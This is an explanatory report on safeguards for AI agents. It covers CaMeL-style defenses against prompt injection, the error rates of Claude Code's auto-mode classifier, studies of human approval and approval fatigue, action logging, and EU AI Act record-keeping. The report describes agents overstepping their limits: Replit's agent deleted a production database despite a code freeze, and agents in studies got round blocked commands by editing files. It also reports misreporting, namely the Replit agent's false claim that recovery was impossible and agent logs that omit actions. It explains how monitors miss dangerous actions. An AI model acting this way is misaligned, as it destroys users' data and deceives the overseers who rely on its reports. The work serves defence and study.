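The two-model design resisted about 99% of the attacks even without policies. Adding the policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by 44% with GPT-5.2 and 47% with MiMo-v2.5. Whether the added protection is worth that reduction depends on what one successful attack could do to a bank account. The completion rates are uncertain because the test had only 16 different tasks. CaMeL might also do better with more careful configuration, since the developers of competing systems ran both this test and the one in *SecureClaw*.

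The design itself blocks some legitimate tasks. If a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, the account number has to come from an untrusted page, so a strict policy will block the payment. Randori lets the privileged model mark certain uses of untrusted information as acceptable when it writes the program, before it has read any outside text. This allows some blocked tasks to be completed, but it weakens the guarantee if the model does it too freely. Randori also tests its program in a simulated environment first, so that errors don't lead it to repeat a real payment.

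*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor to CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, when earlier steps may already have changed something. CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of every path it could take and tests the paths against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the software shows the privileged model where, and the model tries to repair the program. Because the diagram simplifies loops, CaMeLoT can also reject some safe programs.

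*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that click and type on a screen. The privileged model must plan for pop-ups and page layouts it can't see, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data separate as they pass between agents that delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own and 12.9% without CaMeL.

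It is less clear that CaMeL would have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody was attacking the agent. The privileged model would have written its program before encountering the credential mismatch, so the program would probably have contained no deletion. But when the first program fails, CaMeL has the model write another, which could have included a deletion. A policy that allowed the agent to delete only volumes the user had named would have blocked it, provided the agent had no other way to reach Railway. With an unrestricted shell, the agent could have sent the same `curl` command without going through CaMeL.

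### Configuration and rightful access

Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers list this among its limitations, along with the risk that people who get too many approval requests will accept all of them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits to still not fully understanding Amazon's cloud permissions system. When permissions are this hard to manage, people choose whatever works, as the token with access to Crane's whole account suggests, and some write overly broad allow rules.

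Better defaults can reduce the work. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's machine, and the user chooses which projects it covers. CaMeLoT can use a language model to turn rules in plain English into formal ones, but if the model mistranslates a rule, the software will enforce the wrong one.

Even a perfectly configured permission limit cannot stop an agent from misusing access it needs. An agent that handles refunds must be able to pay customers, so it can also pay the wrong customer named Maria Lopez. An agent that tidies a folder must be able to delete files, so it can also delete the only copy of some passwords. A cap on refunds or a recycle bin would reduce the damage but wouldn't prevent the mistake.

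The 19.2% figure includes both avoidable and unavoidable access, because Zhang and colleagues did not block any of the forbidden actions. A read-only forum account would have prevented the post containing sensitive code without hindering the diagnosis. Yue's inbox would have been harder to protect, because read-only access would have worked only while the agent was making suggestions. Once she had approved some of them, the agent would have needed permission to delete. The mail service could then have protected the other messages only if it had received a list of the approved deletions from something outside the model.

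## Human approval in Claude Code and the classifier that replaced it

Permission limits that allow correct refunds also allow mistaken ones, so a person or another system has to judge the actions that the limits allow. In Claude Code, users did this at first. During 2026, Anthropic moved most of this work to an action classifier and published figures on how well people and the classifier performed.

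### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every shell command and file write by default. This protected users who read each request, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that it also kept them from starting a large task and walking away. To avoid the prompts, users could write rules that always allowed certain commands, work in a sandbox, or turn the checks off with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

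People who get many prompts tend to stop reading what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity called this problem, known as approval fatigue, a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts.

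Anthropic launched auto mode that month as an option, mainly for people who would otherwise have turned the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. By 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

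### What the classifier reads and blocks

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the results of those calls and the agent's prose because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

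Each action that reaches the classifier goes through a quick first stage, which outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage processes the same text and reasons before giving a verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security (by turning off logging, for example), running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing reviews or changing shared resources. The classifier then checks for exceptions and for the user's consent. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If someone asks the agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project, the classifier should block the deletion of branches on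 the shared server, because the user may have meant only local copies.

Another of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the PocketOS incident. An agent gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other access tokens. The classifier should block this search because those tokens may belong to a different task. PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor, so this classifier could not have stopped it.

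When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run. Auto mode also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let almost every command past the classifier, such as a rule that allows all Python commands.

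By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context. For instance, it now gets a list of unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them. Anthropic also introduced "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the organisation.

### Error rates in March

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. The table shows the results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

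| Test set | Error counted | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Acceptable action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 acceptable actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. A false alarm matters less here than it would in a system that stops the task, because the agent usually tries something else.

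The 17% figure is the most relevant to unauthorised actions but also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The March article calls auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

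Outside firms later tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through malicious content, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is limited evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off.

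### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

For August's change of default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people who click through prompts in the usual way. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same 1,053 commands.

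The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
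| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have blocked 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone would have blocked.

People and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Perhaps some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous. Human reviewers are less useful as a second check when they mostly make the same mistakes as the classifier, as the testers did here.

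Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also come from differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue also can't fully explain the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

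Anthropic designed the comparison, sells Claude Code and benefits from longer sessions with fewer interruptions. A replication would therefore be useful, although a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by bias alone. A more serious problem is that the testers were paid to take part in a coding study and weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably be more careful, but we can't tell from this experiment how much more.

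The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison must also count refusals of ordinary commands. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate in March suggests it wasn't blocking everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

### What Claude Code users approve

In ordinary use, where the stakes are real, users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in March. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval before starting work. People evidently do push back when they have a whole plan to consider, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach.

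An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer in it was always to refuse.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Many of these users never saw a prompt for the most dangerous commands, so it made no difference how carefully they reviewed the prompts they did see.

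Anthropic also compared the harm done in each mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The agent did harm at that level or above without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

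These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each involved serious harm that nobody requested. If the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions, including all ten harmful ones from each mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The distortion could also go the other way. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

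### Vague requests and unstated limits

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on cases where the danger depends on what the user meant. They wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cancelling computing tasks or cleaning up old files. They made the goal of each request clear but deliberately left out details such as which items the agent could touch.

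Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because edits to files inside the project folder never reached the classifier. Those edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

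*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The equivalent checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%), and the one in Qwen Code approved 28 of 35 (80%). There was no statistically significant evidence that any of the three could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones.

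The classifiers often lacked the information needed to judge whether an action was in scope. In one task, the user asked to delete old experiment files. The benchmark allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result.

Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, then reran the classifiers on the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the classifier's decisions vary between runs. When the agents repeated the full tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the benchmark's own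 answers, so they were complete and correct, which a user's instructions may not be.

The experiment also tested the decision to withhold tool results. Across several models run through the same procedure, supplying tool results didn't reduce misses when the limits were unstated, but it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when they were explicit. The difference was largest for commands that cancel computing jobs, which contain only a job number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. In Anthropic's earlier tests on its own overeager cases, however, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse. Whether supplying tool results helps may depend on how clearly the user has set the limits.

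Users can still help in a way that the 1,053-tester experiment couldn't measure, because they know whose files the agent may delete even if the request doesn't mention it. The testers had no such knowledge of the code they were working on, and didn't need it to recognise a clearly dangerous command.

### How well people supervise agents elsewhere

Other studies also find that people approve many actions they should refuse, though usually not as many as Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants in one group approved or refused every action, and they blocked 59.6% of those that went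 beyond the task.

These participants read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and they saw only 18 prompts, seven of them for actions outside the task. Those seven actions were also milder than a destructive command. Participants who decided on every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some may have approved the extra actions because they welcomed the help.

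In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the first group, even though it had fewer prompts to review. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the model could not block actions itself.

A third group first wrote general rules on spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, the smallest share of any group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule blocks an action only if the user refuses it, and participants approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

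Professional developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often did this. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely.

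Sometimes a prompt gives even an attentive user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

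People also miss mistakes when they have time to look for them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. Like the agents in earlier experiments, they were often confident when they were wrong. In 79% of the failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

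A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a fault-free task came in between. The groups are small, and the study concerns erroneous code, not harmful commands. Still, if one success is enough to make people less careful, they are unlikely to check a prompt carefully after dozens of harmless ones.

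### Prompts that people review better

Better prompts can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient and filename look fine, but the file contains the raw invoices.

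Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
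| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but the reviewer still had to compare this with the original limit. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence added about 8 percentage points, with an interval that includes no effect.

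The best prompt takes twice as long to read as the short one. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take a developer 55 minutes, so this kind of review suits a few important actions better than every command. Half the requests in this study were unsafe. Reviewers would see far fewer unsafe requests in real work and might become less watchful. The prompt also depends on software that traces where each file came from. When Hossain and colleagues tested that software separately, it detected 89.2% of the violations, and the prompt doesn't show the ones it misses.

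Making an agent's work easier to review doesn't guarantee that people will judge it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows its user. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. Among people who missed an error, those using the new design were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one.

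The timing of a check also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) calculated where in a task to ask for confirmation to minimise the total time spent checking and redoing faulty work. In a test with 48 people, this reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The method assumes that people can fix errors by repeating steps, so an irreversible action would need a check beforehand, whatever the effect on time.

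Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself when a session can change live systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

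People who follow this advice have to do a task that most of Anthropic's testers failed. Kunsman is better placed, since he knows the systems, chooses when to pay attention and is responsible for the result. None of these experiments tested people reviewing changes to their own live systems, so we don't know how many dangerous commands such reviewers would catch.

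## Action logs, the Replit incident and the EU's record-keeping rules

Reviewers and classifiers both let some dangerous commands through, and people may discover the damage only later. They then need to find out what the agent did, but the agent's account may be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and then wrongly told its user that the data could not be recovered.

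### What to record

Suppose an employee asks an agent to refund $80 to Maria Lopez for order 9015. The order belongs to customer 4127, but the agent pays customer 4172, who has the same name. A useful log entry would look something like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the action | Request 881 from a named employee, under a rule that allows refunds below $100 without approval |
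| Which agent acted, and with which credential | Refund agent, run 36, using its own payment token |
| Tool and arguments | `issue_refund`, order 9015, customer 4172, $80 |
| State before the action | Order 9015 belongs to customer 4127; no earlier refund |
| Result | Payment accepted at 14:32:07, transaction 55310 |

The tool call and its result look like an ordinary refund. Someone reading the log can find the mistake only by comparing the customer number in the call with the one in the earlier state. The first line matters for determining whether the agent exceeded its authority. A log also needs to identify the agent separately from its credential. If Railway had recorded only the token used in the PocketOS deletion, the entry would have pointed to Jer Crane, who created the token.

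The earlier state takes the most resources to keep. The system can save just the rows that an action changes, since copying a whole database before every action is rarely practical. Scripts are harder to log, because an entry for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show which files the script altered. To record those changes, the system needs snapshots like the ones Qu and colleagues took, or the database's own record of changes.

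The harness has the exact tool call and result, so it can record both without involving the model. A log that the agent writes is model output, so it can omit an action, as some agents' reports in *AgentAbstain* did, or describe one that never happened. An agent that can edit its log could also delete entries while tidying a folder, so the log should be stored where the agent has no permission to change it. The agent's explanations are still worth keeping if the log labels them as the agent's words.

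### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community for people starting software businesses. He began blogging about Replit on 12 July 2025, according to a Register article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). He was using Replit's agent to build an app with a database of business executives' contact details, and had told it not to change any code without permission. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during a "code freeze".

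Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. It also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, could not restore it. In his next post, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

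The agent's account was therefore accurate about the deletion but not about the recovery, so a user who believed all of it would have given up on data that still existed.

According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr's website reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, which supports the second explanation. The documentation at least partly covered the question, since The Stack quotes a passage from Replit's quick-start guide stating that a rollback includes database changes. But the passage refers to rolling back the development environment, and the agent had deleted production data, so even a user who had read it might have been unsure whether a rollback would restore the data.

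Some reports repeated as fact the agent's mistaken claim that the deletion was irreversible. Analytics India Magazine wrote that "the AI's own logs" confirmed it. The magazine probably meant the agent's messages, since the rollback later worked. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which includes AI-generated text, refers to "permanent data loss".

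The accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune writes that Lemkin did it manually, while the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article, based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, that credits Replit. Both accounts agree that the data was recovered, but the claim that the agent panicked has much weaker support because it rests on the agent's own words. A log could show which command the agent ran and what it had read just before, but not whether anything like panic occurred.

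Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which would have kept this agent away from the live data. Masad also announced a one-click restore, a planning-only mode, and a requirement that agents have access to Replit's internal documentation.

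### Undoing the damage

People need both a log and a copy of the data to repair damage. The log shows what changed and when, but they can't rebuild a deleted database from an entry that records only the deletion. Replit's current documentation describes point-in-time recovery, which returns a production database to a chosen moment, and scheduled backups, which save one full copy a day while the database is active.

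Suppose the daily copy runs at 02:00, an agent deletes the customer table at 15:00, and someone notices at 17:00. Restoring the daily copy would lose 13 hours of changes made before the deletion. Restoring the database to 14:59 would lose almost none of them, but it requires knowing when the deletion happened, which the log records. Either way, the restored database would lack valid orders added to other tables between 15:00 and 17:00. If the log recorded those orders in full, the company could add them again.

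Other actions have effects that no backup can reverse. The company can use the log to find the customer who received the mistaken refund and ask for the money back, but the customer may already have spent it. An e-mail containing a password stays in the recipient's inbox, so the practical fix is to change the password.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

In a long agent run, the mistake that causes a failure may come many steps before the damage is visible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find that mistake in the failure logs of multi-agent systems. The models have to identify the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

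The researchers compared three methods. In "all-at-once", a model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step. In "step-by-step", it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

For a log of 64 steps, the first of these methods needs one query, the step-by-step method needs up to 64, and the binary search needs six. Each is vulnerable to a different kind of error. If a step-by-step judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps and its errors are independent, it has a 38% chance of reaching a mistake at step 20 without stopping too soon. In the binary search, one wrong answer sends the model to the wrong half of the log, and later answers can't correct this. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all six are right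 about 53% of the time.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The gap is not surprising, since picking one agent from a small group is easier than picking one step from a long log. But an investigator needs the step to know which command to prevent next time. The study dates from the first half of 2025, and today's much stronger models may do considerably better.

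Tracing is easier when software can work out the right move, as ALFWorld's planner did for Lin and colleagues. A company's customer database has no such planner, so a person or a model has to judge each step.

Correctly identifying the decisive step doesn't settle who was responsible for the harm. In the Replit case, the agent ran the destructive commands, but Replit had built a product in which an agent doing development work could reach production data. Masad accepted that this should not have been possible. A log of the agent's actions would contain the commands, but the missing separation between databases would appear only in a record of permissions and settings. The authorisation line in a log entry can help assign responsibility by showing whether a person requested the action, a rule allowed it or the agent chose it alone.

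### Test cases for runtime signals

Logs can also provide the examples needed to test a confidence score or a probe. For each recorded action, a reviewer can note whether it did what the task required and, separately, whether the user had authorised it. Most of the confidence experiments measured only task success.

The log has to contain enough information to calculate the confidence signal. With an open-weight model, a developer can run the saved text through the model again and read the token probabilities and activations for each action. With a closed model, the developer has to save any available signal when the agent acts. Checking whether reruns agree also requires the earlier state of the database, because the new runs must start from the same point as the original.

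A test set made only of reported incidents would be misleading. People report the harm they notice, so the set would leave out failures nobody noticed. It would also lack the ordinary actions needed to measure a detector's false-alarm rate. Reviewers need to label a random sample of routine actions before the log is used to set an alarm threshold. The log should also include actions that a classifier blocked. Because these actions never ran, a reviewer has to judge what would have happened.

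### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use.

The Act specifies what a log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, as the appliedAI Institute points out. Those systems must at least record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For an agent that approves benefits, the provider (the company that develops or markets the system) has to decide which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logging the arguments passed to a tool or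 the state before an action, though a wrong decision would be hard to trace without them.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must report the risk and suspend the system's use.

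Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limitations, recognise the tendency to over-rely on their output, override them, and stop them in a safe state. The Stack's account of the Replit case shows why a person's presence is not enough. Lemkin could read the agent's messages but at first had no good way to tell which were false. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Such a requirement might not have achieved much, given how many dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's experiment.

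IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart isn't evidence of oversight. A company needs a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention, a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally and someone who knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* An agent is high-risk under the same tests as any other AI system. It is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

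Whether the logging rules apply therefore depends more on the agent's job than on the power of its model. An agent that summarises internal documents may come with few legal duties, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, but connecting it to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants may make its use high-risk. Annex III doesn't list writing software as a high-risk use, so an ordinary coding agent like Replit's would probably fall outside the logging rules, even though it can delete a company's database. The same is probably true of an agent that refunds shoppers.

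How a company markets an agent could change this. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost any purpose counts as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that linked agents also count as one system under the draft when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent collect job applications, another score them and a third send the rejections.

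The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, the Act's logging, retention and oversight duties don't yet apply to any agent.

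The new regulation leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. But the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 19 for some regulated products where other EU safety laws already provide equivalent protection.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent launched in 2026 could remain exempt from the logging rules for years. Replacing its underlying model might well count as a significant change, so products that developers update often could soon lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

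### Why a log cannot stop the first irreversible action

A complete log entry includes the action's result, so the system can't finish writing it until the action has run. The harness could record the proposed call first, which would preserve evidence if the system crashed halfway through, but recording the call doesn't stop it from running. To stop it, a person or program must review the call and be able to refuse it before the harness executes it, through an approval prompt, a classifier or a permission limit.

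A log can help stop a series of actions partway through. Suppose an agent is deleting 500 e-mails at a rate of one per second. A program reading the log raises an alarm after the tenth deletion, and an employee takes 30 seconds to revoke the agent's access. The agent deletes about 40 e-mails. If it had emptied the mailbox with a single command, the alarm would have come after all 500 were gone.

The stop function that Article 14 requires has the same limitation when a single command does the harm, because nobody can press the button in time. A delay before deletions become final, like the 48 hours Railway now applies, lets people cancel a deletion, but only if they see it in the log or notice the missing data before the delay ends.
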